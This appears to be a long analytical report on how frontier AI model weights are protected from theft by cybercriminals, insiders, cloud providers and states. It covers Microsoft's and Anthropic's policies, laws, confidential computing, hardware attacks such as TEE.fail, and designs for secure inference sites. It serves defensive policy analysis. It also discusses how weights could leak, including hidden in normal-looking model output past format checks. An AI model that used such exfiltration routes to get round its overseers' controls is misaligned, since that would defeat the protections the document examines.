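SFI's general controls help protect weights even though its objectives don't name them, since a stolen password fails at a strong login page whatever system is behind it. But a lab or regulator has no way to check how well the weights are covered. SFI could reach 99% on every measure while a new training cluster was in the remaining 1%, and the published figures wouldn't show it. If SFI had an objective for weights, Microsoft could report how many people can read them, how long it keeps the access logs, and how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Microsoft may track these things internally. Publicly, it addresses the security of its most capable models in a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework.

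## What does Microsoft promise for frontier weights, and against whom?

Microsoft promises to protect the weights of its own high-risk models against most cybercriminals and insiders, but it has not publicly promised to protect any model against a state. The promises are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, which ties a model's security to the harm it could do. They do not normally cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models on Azure. Microsoft's published cards for its main reasoning model and its first cybersecurity model contain no rating, so outsiders can't tell what level of protection the framework gives either one.

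### How a model gets its rating

The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and 15 other AI developers made in May 2024. Microsoft now tracks five dangerous abilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping with cyberattacks; doing expert work autonomously, including AI research; undermining human control; and manipulating people on a large scale. It rates models low, medium, high or critical on the first three. It added the last two in 2026 and has not yet set thresholds for them, so it has no published basis for tightening a model's security because of either one.

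The thresholds are descriptions rather than test scores. These are the ones for cyberattacks and autonomy, in shortened form:

| Rating | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Helps an unskilled attacker with simple phishing and choosing targets, but not with carrying out an attack | Does software work worth a few hours of human labour, but needs help with complex errors |
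| High | Meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill to mount highly disruptive attacks | Does several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
| Critical | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert team defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft first screens a model with general tests of reasoning, coding and planning, during training and again before release. If the model shows frontier abilities, Microsoft examines it more closely and tries to bring out everything it can do, for instance by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, as a thief probably would.

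Microsoft bases the security for a model's weights on the risk rating the model gets before safeguards are added. This is a sound rule, because a thief can remove a model's refusals. A model rated high may become safe enough to release once it refuses dangerous requests, but Microsoft must still protect its weights as it would any high-risk model's.

### The security attached to each rating

Every model that Microsoft screens gets "robust baseline security protection", which the company does not describe further. For models rated high, it promises measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It gives three kinds of example:

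- Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams.
- It encrypts the weights and uses several layers of defence, in case one fails.
- It has skilled testers, from outside the company where appropriate, simulate attempts to steal the weights.

Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for models rated critical, but says that security practices need further work before they can protect such models. The requirements "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines and networks that hold weights.

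| Microsoft's rating | Attackers Microsoft names | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | None | Unclear, because Microsoft does not describe the baseline |
| High | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 |
| Critical | None | Possibly SL4, judging by the likely limits on outgoing data |

The match with SL3 is loose. Microsoft's examples don't include two of RAND's SL3 measures (central storage on dedicated devices and approval by several people), though Microsoft may use both. It also doesn't specify how many people may access the weights or how many layers of defence protect them.

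These promises don't mention state attackers. The simulated attacks must imitate "relevant threat actors", which could include states, but Microsoft doesn't promise that its defences will withstand a state's methods. It could therefore fully keep its promise for a high-rated model and still lose the weights to a group such as Storm-0558 or Midnight Blizzard.

Timing would also be a problem for a critical model, because physical limits on outgoing data have to be in place before training produces weights worth stealing, and a company can't easily add them to a busy cluster once the model gets its rating. Screening during training should give some warning, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate.

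*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) criticises Microsoft for not prohibiting the deployment of critical-risk models, which are subject only to "further review and mitigations". The threshold tables do require only that, but elsewhere in the framework Microsoft commits to reducing a model's risk to low or medium before release. For weights, the weakness is that Microsoft does not specify whether poor protection against theft counts as a risk that requires a pause. A critical-risk model that reliably refused dangerous requests might therefore pass its final assessment even if a state could break into the cluster holding its weights.

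### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The security promises hardly changed in the revision. The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), contains the same promise for high-rated models and the same list of likely measures for critical ones. It also contains the same sentence about needing "further work and investment", so Microsoft reported no progress on critical-level security after a year. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) confirms that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

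Microsoft has added RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting "unreleased model weights" and critical infrastructure. "Unreleased" almost certainly means not published for download, which would include the weights of models that customers already use through a service. But Microsoft does not choose a level, and a company could use the scale as a benchmark whether it stops at SL2 or aims for SL5.

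Some checks became less frequent. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its closer examination of a model at least every six months. It now does so only when the model's risks change materially, though it still does the simpler screening every six months. It also reviews the framework every year instead of every six months.

The change in which models Microsoft screens may have the largest effect on weights. The 2025 version covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities, any model it expected to have them, and any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 calculations. The 2026 version covers models that fall under frontier AI laws, such as those of the European Union, California and New York, and models that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned.

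The laws rely mainly on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU presumes a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 calculations, while California's threshold is 10^26. For large general models, the new rule is therefore stricter than Microsoft's old one. But a small model with one dangerous skill could now fall outside the framework, even if Microsoft expected it to be the best in the world at that skill.

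### Whose weights the framework covers

Microsoft probably doesn't mean its framework to cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although a rule that covers "any model" under these laws would include it if read literally. Microsoft has a separate rule for other companies' models that it fine-tunes, which would be pointless if the framework already covered them all. Microsoft also twice describes the framework as governing "first party frontier model development".

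Microsoft counts fine-tuning as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The European Commission's guidelines use the same fraction to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider. If Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it sets the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of 10^25. Adapting an OpenAI model for an office assistant would rarely come close to the threshold, so the framework leaves out nearly all the OpenAI weights on Azure.

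Those weights still benefit from the Secure Future Initiative and the 2026 security pact. Unpublished contracts may set stricter terms. Among public promises, OpenAI's own apply most directly to the weights.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the new laws. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. In the new framework, OpenAI promises to encrypt weights in storage and in transit, monitor them continuously, log access in detail and require approval from several people. It limits how fast authorised staff can access model parameters through its interfaces, and it runs models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. It screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity. Outside assessors test its security controls.

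These commitments are more specific than Microsoft's in some respects. For example, they include approval by several people, an SL3 measure that Microsoft doesn't list. But OpenAI names only insiders as attackers and sets no security level.

It is also unclear how the commitments work on another company's machines. OpenAI promises access controls and inspections for the buildings that host its models, but doesn't specify who inspects a Microsoft data centre. A Microsoft engineer who maintains the servers is not an OpenAI employee and not obviously an OpenAI contractor, so OpenAI's screening may not apply. Because OpenAI has no access to the copies that Microsoft hosts, Microsoft would have to do the logging and require the approvals for them. Anthropic has its own security policy for Claude, but what its wording means for cloud providers is disputed.

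### What rating would the MAI models get?

In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains none and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. Microsoft AI's Foundry catalogue entry for the model has none either. The transparency report lists cyber misuse among the main risks the developers examined, but it also gives no classification.

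The framework may not have applied to MAI-Thinking-1. Training a model takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of training text. The model has 35 billion active parameters, and IntuitionLabs, a software company, reports that Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens. That gives about 6.3 × 10^24 calculations, less than two-thirds of the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of California's. Later training stages would have had to add almost 60% more calculations for the model to cross the EU threshold.

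If Microsoft did rate it, it probably gave it a medium rating for autonomy. A score of 52.8% on realistic software tasks is well short of "the vast majority" of coding tasks. MAI Code 2 is a better candidate for a high rating, given Microsoft's figures for it.

The cybersecurity models are a harder test because a state's hackers could use a stolen one immediately. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model the company released in July for use in MDASH, a system of several AI models that look for software flaws and help fix them. When Microsoft replaced 80% of the models in MDASH with this one, the system's score on CyberGym, a set of more than 1,500 tasks based on real software flaws, rose from 88.4% to 95.95%.

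The model was less impressive on its own. It scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an AI can exploit flaws in web applications. It scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system.

These results fall between two of Microsoft's ratings. A model rated medium can't help carry out an attack, but this one could exploit some web applications. A model rated high would meaningfully help people of modest skill mount highly disruptive attacks, and the ExploitGym scores suggest that this one would not. If Microsoft settled on medium, its framework would commit it to no more than baseline protection for the weights.

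The scores may also understate what a thief could do with the model. Microsoft tested the version it released, which has safety training that discourages offensive work, but a thief could retrain it. According to Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Data Card*, the training tasks included writing proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Microsoft's security experts tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and an independent assessor reported no critical-severity findings, but the card does not give a rating based on any of this.

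The model almost certainly falls below the legal thresholds for computing power. It has 5 billion active parameters, so training it past the EU threshold would take about 330 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as reported for MAI-Thinking-1. It is a fine-tuned version of a Microsoft coding model, so it could still fall under Microsoft's own rule if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Microsoft has not published that figure.

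A small model is also quicker to steal. At one byte per parameter, this model's 137 billion parameters occupy 137 gigabytes, which would take about 13 days to copy at 1 megabit a second. Microsoft restricts the model to approved customers because its skills are dangerous if misused, but the model card does not mention protecting the weights. The same gap would apply to its successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, if it is a similar size.

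### What the law adds

Three recent sets of rules require developers of frontier models to secure their weights or publish how they do so. None explicitly requires protection against nation-states.

| Rules | Attackers they mention | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Outsiders other than states, insiders, and any others the company expects | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office |
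| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | "Internal or external parties" | Large companies that train frontier models | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely follows California | Large companies that develop frontier models | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The European rules require the most. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which Microsoft and OpenAI have both signed, explains how to do this. A company must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, then take measures that achieve this goal. The list must at least include non-state outsiders and insiders, much like Microsoft's promise for high-rated models. But it must also include any other attackers the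 company expects, and after two breaches by state hackers, Microsoft would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect more.

Microsoft may have named states in documents it has not published. Signatories give the AI Office their full security framework, while the public may see only a summary, and OpenAI describes its own published policy as a summary. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a template for such frameworks that signatories to the Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. By that standard, a list of measures that critical models "will likely" need seems weak.

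The Code's security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. That is reasonable, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than a free one. The exemption may well cover MAI-Thinking-1, now that Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it would not cover OpenAI's best models.

California's law works mainly through disclosure. A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer that promises to stop most criminals can comply and still have its model stolen by a nation-state. A company that promised to stop nation-states would take on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer promises avoid.

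New York's legislature originally passed a bill requiring protection against misuse and unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which plausibly covered nation states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

All three sets of rules place the duty on the company that develops the model, not the one that hosts it. OpenAI names its American operating company as responsible for compliance in California and its Irish subsidiary in the EU, even for models in Microsoft's data centers. The EU's duty to secure a model's physical infrastructure affects hosts indirectly, because OpenAI can meet it on Azure only if Microsoft agrees to suitable terms. Cloud providers have their own duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, but these do not set a standard for model weights.

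Microsoft has agreements that let American and British government institutes evaluate how its AI models behave and whether people can misuse them. Neither agreement, as Microsoft describes it, includes checking whether someone could steal the weights.

The rules also differ on whether anyone has to report a theft. Under the EU's Code, a company must notify the AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer that lost a model to a foreign intelligence service might not have to report it. Both duties fall on the developer, so if someone stole a copy of an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts, the EU's five days would start only when OpenAI found out.

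## Can an AI lab protect its weights from its own cloud provider?

An AI lab can make it hard for most of a cloud provider's staff to read its weights, but it has no reliable way to stop the provider itself, which owns the building, the machines and some of the software beneath the model. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that a lab's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. His argument about Anthropic also applies to any other lab that rents computers, including OpenAI.

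### Habryka's argument

Habryka started from Anthropic's promise, in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that applied at the time, to make its more dangerous models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic called this level of protection ASL-3, on its own scale, which differs from RAND's. The attackers it had in mind included criminals, terrorists, its own employees and "corporate espionage teams". Habryka took the last group to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

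He then inferred that copies of the weights were in many of Amazon's and Google's ordinary data centres, without the precautions of a high-security government cloud, because Claude was available in so many of their cloud regions. He assumed the same of Microsoft, which had just announced its deal with Anthropic. That assumption was probably premature, but the inference has held for Microsoft too since some Claude models moved onto Azure's machines in June 2026.

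The provider controls access to those buildings. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or entry records that the provider could not alter. If a senior executive wanted the weights, staff could change the records, or start a new copy of Claude on a machine they had prepared. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then read the weights from the machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on how to prevent this, but Habryka noted that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres.

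He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise. He thought theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He compared the scandal that would probably follow to the one over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a risk Volkswagen took despite its size. His complaint was that Anthropic had promised protection against a whole class of attackers, however unlikely they were to try.

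The claim about physical access is the weakest part of the argument, because someone can be near a server without being able to read the data on it. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged staff cannot log in to a customer's machine. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such designs.

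In a postscript, Habryka guessed that many attackers weaker than a state could now get Claude's weights, because he understood Microsoft's data centre security to be "substantially worse" than Google's or Amazon's. He gave no evidence for this and wrote that he had left it out of his main argument because he was "really not confident" of it. The two state breaches do little to support it, since the hackers got in through keys and accounts and never needed to enter a data centre.

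### Who counts as an insider?

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether Anthropic was therefore confident that a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy had dealt with the concern.

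The first of these defences is that Anthropic's protections would stop the attack, and the second is that Anthropic never promised to stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, relied mainly on the second. In the May change, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it promised to stop, meaning insiders who have access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for it. Karnofsky thought the term naturally covered people at a cloud provider as well as Anthropic's employees, and cited CISA's definition of an insider threat. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

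Habryka answered that "insiders" meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition exempted 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought the number was much smaller, because he meant only people with authorised access to the weights, and few people at the providers had that.

This clarification greatly narrowed the exemption. A technician who can open a server but has no permission to read the model would not be an exempt insider, so Anthropic would have to protect its weights against that technician. Karnofsky agreed and said his impression was that Anthropic did so, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners' security. Habryka was still doubtful when the exchange ended.

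The wording of the policy mostly supports Habryka. Anthropic attached its definition of insider risk to the words "internal employees". A separate clause required it to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, which would mean little if the partner's staff were exempt. When Anthropic explained the May change, it argued that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft hardly affected the risk. That argument is much weaker if the exemption also covers several outside companies. In Karnofsky's favour, the definition itself depends on what someone can access and does not mention who employs them.

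The dispute matters less for theft by states. Anthropic had separately excluded state programmes that specifically target it, including through "insider compromise", so neither reading of the promise covers a foreign intelligence service that recruited a Microsoft engineer. In its May 2025 report on the new protections, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting weights against "non-state threat actors".

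### What Anthropic promises now

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but Anthropic instead removed most of the detail. In the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer lists the attackers those protections should stop, defines an insider or mentions cloud providers. A designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That officer could insist on security terms for a host like Microsoft, but any such terms are not public.

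Anthropic now discusses defence against states, as a recommendation to the whole industry. It thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once a model can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally. For models that can automate AI research, it adds that companies bound by a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime would address the risk from a rival cloud provider by agreement rather than engineering, but none exists.

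In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still aims to be highly protected against most attackers, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after it judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

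Both measures would hinder a hacker who had stolen an Anthropic engineer's password. They would do much less against the cloud provider, because reading a server's memory directly requires neither an Anthropic account nor the cluster's network connection.

Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platform. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and makes more use of "bare-metal" machines, which are rented without the software providers usually use to share a machine between customers. In its own data centre, Anthropic would no longer depend on an outside cloud provider. On a rented bare-metal machine, it has to trust less of the provider's software, but the provider's technicians can still reach the hardware.

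### How hardware can keep a provider out

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to a provider that a lab does not fully trust. For model weights it works in four steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights before uploading them, and keeps the key somewhere the provider does not control.
2. A machine starts in a protected mode. Its chips compute a fingerprint of the software they are loading, and sign it with a secret that the chip maker built into them. This signed proof is called an attestation.
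3. The lab's key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software the lab has approved. If both are right, it sends the key in a form that only that protected software can open.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

If a Microsoft administrator changed the software to leak the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key service would not release the key. If they tried to read the memory through the machine's ordinary management software, the processor would show them only encrypted data. AI chips are slightly different. Nvidia's H100 blocks the rest of the machine from reading its memory but does not encrypt that memory, which is in the same sealed package as the chip.

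The attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If a flaw in the approved program lets an outsider run commands inside it, the outsider can read the weights, and every check will still pass. The lab therefore has to keep the program small, remove remote logins and examine every update before adding its fingerprint to the approved list.

### What Azure offers

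Azure sells something for each of the four steps, but a lab that uses all of Microsoft's versions ends up trusting Microsoft again.

| Step | What Azure offers | Whom the lab has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Encryption with keys that Microsoft or the customer manages | Nobody else, if the lab encrypts the files before uploading them |
| Proof of the software | Confidential virtual machines, including a type with an H100 chip, and a service that checks attestations | The chip makers, and Microsoft if the lab uses its checking service |
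| Key release | Key services that release a key only to a machine that passes the check | Microsoft, unless the lab runs a key service elsewhere |
| Decryption in protected memory | The same confidential machines | The chip makers, and anyone who can reach the hardware |

The size of frontier models is an obstacle. Azure's confidential H100 machine has one AI chip with 94 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least 11 of these machines and a protected way for their chips to exchange data. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also support confidential computing and extend it to the links between chips. But Nvidia presented a later system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as the first to protect a whole rack, including its processors, AI chips and links. That suggests the GB300 racks Microsoft built for OpenAI lack protection for the whole rack.

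Neither Microsoft nor the labs appear to have confirmed that any frontier model on Azure runs under confidential computing. In 2024 Microsoft previewed a confidential version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but it was meant to keep customers' recordings private, not to protect the model's weights, which anyone can download.

Anthropic's plans suggest that confidential computing was not yet routine there in early 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether it could use the technology throughout the research and development of its models. In April it chose two other projects. One was a way to verify that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which guards against tampering but not theft. The other was a small prototype of a research environment under extreme security. Anthropic might still use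 confidential computing to serve finished models, which is easier than using it for research because the software changes less often.

By October, Anthropic was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has not specified whether these will be in its own buildings or a cloud provider's. It also acknowledged that its prototype work had focused on how much isolation would reduce productivity, and had not covered comparable physical security.

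### Where the protection fails

In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access can defeat the memory protection of Intel's and AMD's server processors. Two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device placed between the processor and its memory modules. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for TEE.fail.

TEE.fail matters more for model weights because the attack recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can forge the proof in step 2, and the lab's key service may then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The paper also shows that this undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which rely on the processor they are attached to.

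A lab can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from chips it has registered in advance, so that a key stolen from another machine is useless. This does not help much against the provider, which has the registered chips in its own building.

Such a theft also avoids having to move a very large file out of a data centre unnoticed. A decryption key is typically only 32 bytes long, so no cap on outgoing data would stop a thief from taking one. The thief would still need the encrypted weights, but staff may guard those less closely because they think encryption keeps the weights safe. Labs therefore have reason to limit and log the copying of encrypted weights too, and to encrypt each site's copy with a different key.

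Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. So the manufacturers' guarantees do not cover the attack that Habryka described, in which the owner of the building works on the hardware.

The lab also depends on the provider's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a machine. On many of Azure's confidential machines, a layer written by Microsoft runs inside the protected area, beneath the customer's operating system. Malicious code in that layer could read whatever the customer decrypts. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the layer, so a lab could in principle approve only versions it has inspected. Accepting any version signed by Microsoft is much more convenient, but it means trusting Microsoft to keep the signing key safe. Storm-0558 obtained a different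 kind of Microsoft signing key, and Microsoft never established how.

### A disloyal provider, a disloyal employee and a state

**A disloyal provider** is the scenario in which Microsoft decides, as a company, to take a lab's weights. The lab's technical defences would be at their weakest because Microsoft would control the building, the entry records and the firmware. The main protection is that Microsoft could face prosecution and lawsuits, and other customers would have reason to leave Azure.

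Microsoft already has a licence to OpenAI's models, so it has little reason to steal them. It would have more reason to steal Claude's weights, because its MAI models compete with Claude and it has no known right to those weights. Habryka's estimate of 6% for all three companies together still seems high, since several people would have to keep such a theft secret.

**A disloyal employee** has far less power than the company. A technician may be able to open a server without knowing which model it runs, and an administrator may be able to manage thousands of servers without being allowed inside the building. Neither can easily alter every log. Confidential computing works well against the administrator, who never touches the hardware. Ordinary physical security works better against the technician: locked racks, cameras, two people for every repair, and alarms when someone opens a machine.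 A limit on network traffic would not stop a technician who got hold of readable weights, because they could carry out a terabyte on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Labs can also plant decoy files that look like model weights and raise an alarm when someone opens them. Anthropic included such decoys in its 2024 plans for ASL-3. An employee searching for the real weights could not easily tell them from the decoys. Decoys would do little against Microsoft as a company if its staff could see which files the working model loads.

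**A state** can work through either of them, and the best defence depends on which it chooses. If it hacks Microsoft's control plane, it gains many of the company's powers over software but no physical access to the data centre. Confidential computing helps most against this kind of attack, by hackers like Storm-0558, and less against Microsoft itself. An attacker who forged an administrator's login, as the actor token flaw would have allowed, could copy encrypted weights from Azure but could not get the key if the lab's key service ignored Azure logins and released keys only to attested machines.

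If a state recruits or coerces an employee of the cloud provider, it can combine that person's access with its own specialists and equipment. An ordinary technician is unlikely to carry out a hardware attack from a research paper, but an intelligence service could build the device and show the technician where to fit it. It could also put pressure on staff who live within its reach. Microsoft's use of engineers in China for American defence systems illustrates this risk. It would help to vet staff, require two people at each repair, and install sensors that erase a machine's keys when someone opens it. To withstand a leading state's best effort, the lab would probably need a purpose-built site.

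The government of the country where a provider is based may also be able to legally order it to hand over data and keep the order secret, however loyal the provider is to its customer. If the lab alone holds the keys, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted files unless the government also forces it to attack its own hardware. Microsoft's own MAI models lack this protection because no outside lab holds their keys, and OpenAI may not be able to withhold the keys to its models that Microsoft runs itself.

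## What would it take to keep a state out of a data centre that serves AI models?

To keep a leading state away from a model, an operator would probably need a purpose-built site with no ordinary internet connection, software that rarely changes and very few people inside. Microsoft could meet some of these requirements by continuing to improve its cloud, but others conflict with what customers want from it, such as fast service in many countries and constant updates.

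### A site that only answers questions

RAND's August 2026 report proposes "secure inference data centers", SL5 sites used only for inference, which means running trained models. The design divides each site into strictly separated zones connected by one-way data links. Formally verified rules govern what passes between zones.

The one-way links are called data diodes. A typical one has a light source on the sending side and a sensor on the receiving side, with no hardware to send light back. Software cannot reverse the link, so a hacker who controls the machines at both ends still can't send data the wrong way. The receiver also can't confirm that a message has arrived, so the sender has to include extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors.

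Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. Proofs become much harder as a system grows, so RAND proposes keeping features to a minimum and verifying the design from the first concept down to the circuits. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so a circuit that leaks information through its power consumption could pass.

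A simple site of this kind could handle a question in five steps:

1. The question arrives in an outer zone, where ordinary servers check the user's account and convert the text to a fixed format.
2. A diode carries it inwards, and a verified checker rejects anything in the wrong format or over the permitted length.
3. Machines in the inner zone, which hold the weights, write the answer.
4. A second checker inspects the answer's format and size, and a second diode carries it out at a capped speed.
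5. The outer zone sends the answer to the user.

Nobody outside can log in to the inner machines or request a file from them. Someone who stole every password in the outer zone could read questions and answers, but would still have to get through the two checkers to reach the weights.

The outgoing link is the weakest point, because a format check can't detect part of the model hidden in normal-looking text. A site that answers 10,000 people at once, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, sends out 16 megabits a second, enough to carry a terabyte in about six days. If an intruder who had corrupted the inner software could use only 1% of that traffic without making the answers look odd, stealing a terabyte would take about 19 months. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outgoing traffic by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclosure and releasing only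 the final answer.

A secure site also can't stop a state from learning from a model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), three American security agencies accuse six Chinese companies of using ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and resellers to extract billions of tokens from American models to train their own. If the weights stay secret, a rival has to settle for imitating the model this way.

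RAND's summary of the design contains no figures for cost, construction time or lost performance. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limits on connectivity, software and physical access would rule out many other uses. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim that such a site can be built today seems to rest on the components rather than on a working example.

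Similar choices appear in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026). They began with the losses a data centre must prevent, removed every step and feature it could do without, and only then set rules for the remaining parts. They ended up with custom equipment, restricted deliveries, minimal staff on site and a service that tolerates delays and interruptions. They also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". If they are right, years of further reform would make Microsoft's ordinary cloud safer but would not turn it into such a site.

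### Buildings, staff and chips for SL5

The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale. The network it describes has no outside connection and no part the public can use. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that read the weights. Programmers can't write or try out code interactively in these enclaves, and every program must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it enters.

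The draft bases its building requirements on the American government's rules for rooms where intelligence staff handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside. Because computers give off faint radio signals that a spy can interpret, the racks holding the weights need shielding that weakens those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power.

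Staff fall into five tiers by what they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form based on the one for American security clearances, and the company interviews people in the top two tiers and their referees. It repeats the screening every 13 to 18 months, most often for the highest tier. Only people in that tier may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter a state, and list this among their open questions.

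The AI chips must prevent the rest of the server from accessing their memory, encrypt the data they exchange, run only signed code and resist tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which still rely partly on the server's main processor, don't meet this standard. A lab also has to guard against programs that are harmless individually but can leak weights when run in a particular order.

Buyers can't add such features to finished chips, so they have to negotiate with manufacturers years ahead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist tampering by a top state takes 18 months to four years to develop. RAND's more optimistic view may be compatible with this, because a site with very few visitors and well-guarded machines depends less on each chip's ability to withstand an attack by someone holding it.

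The SL5 Task Force wants a lab to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to. Most of the buildings and chips would have to be in place before the decision.

American standards work is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, held a workshop on securing AI data centres on 22 and 23 July 2026. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, on a RAND standard for SL3 and on "AI705", an adaptation of the government's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. The speakers included someone from Amazon's cloud division but no one from Microsoft, though Microsoft staff may have attended.

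Days later NIST published a draft analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It recommends continuously checking every user, device and program, using confidential computing, keeping thorough logs and requiring human approval for critical actions. The draft leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, and it sets no required security level for operators. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centres still lack established security standards of their own.

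### How a commercial cloud differs

The typical AI data centre in the NIST draft is much closer to Azure than to RAND's design. Its tenants sometimes share a single AI chip, and an outsider can become a tenant by opening an account. Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, points out that a Chinese company can rent the server next door. Renting a server lets an attacker look from the inside for flaws in the separation between tenants, though it doesn't in itself give them another tenant's weights.

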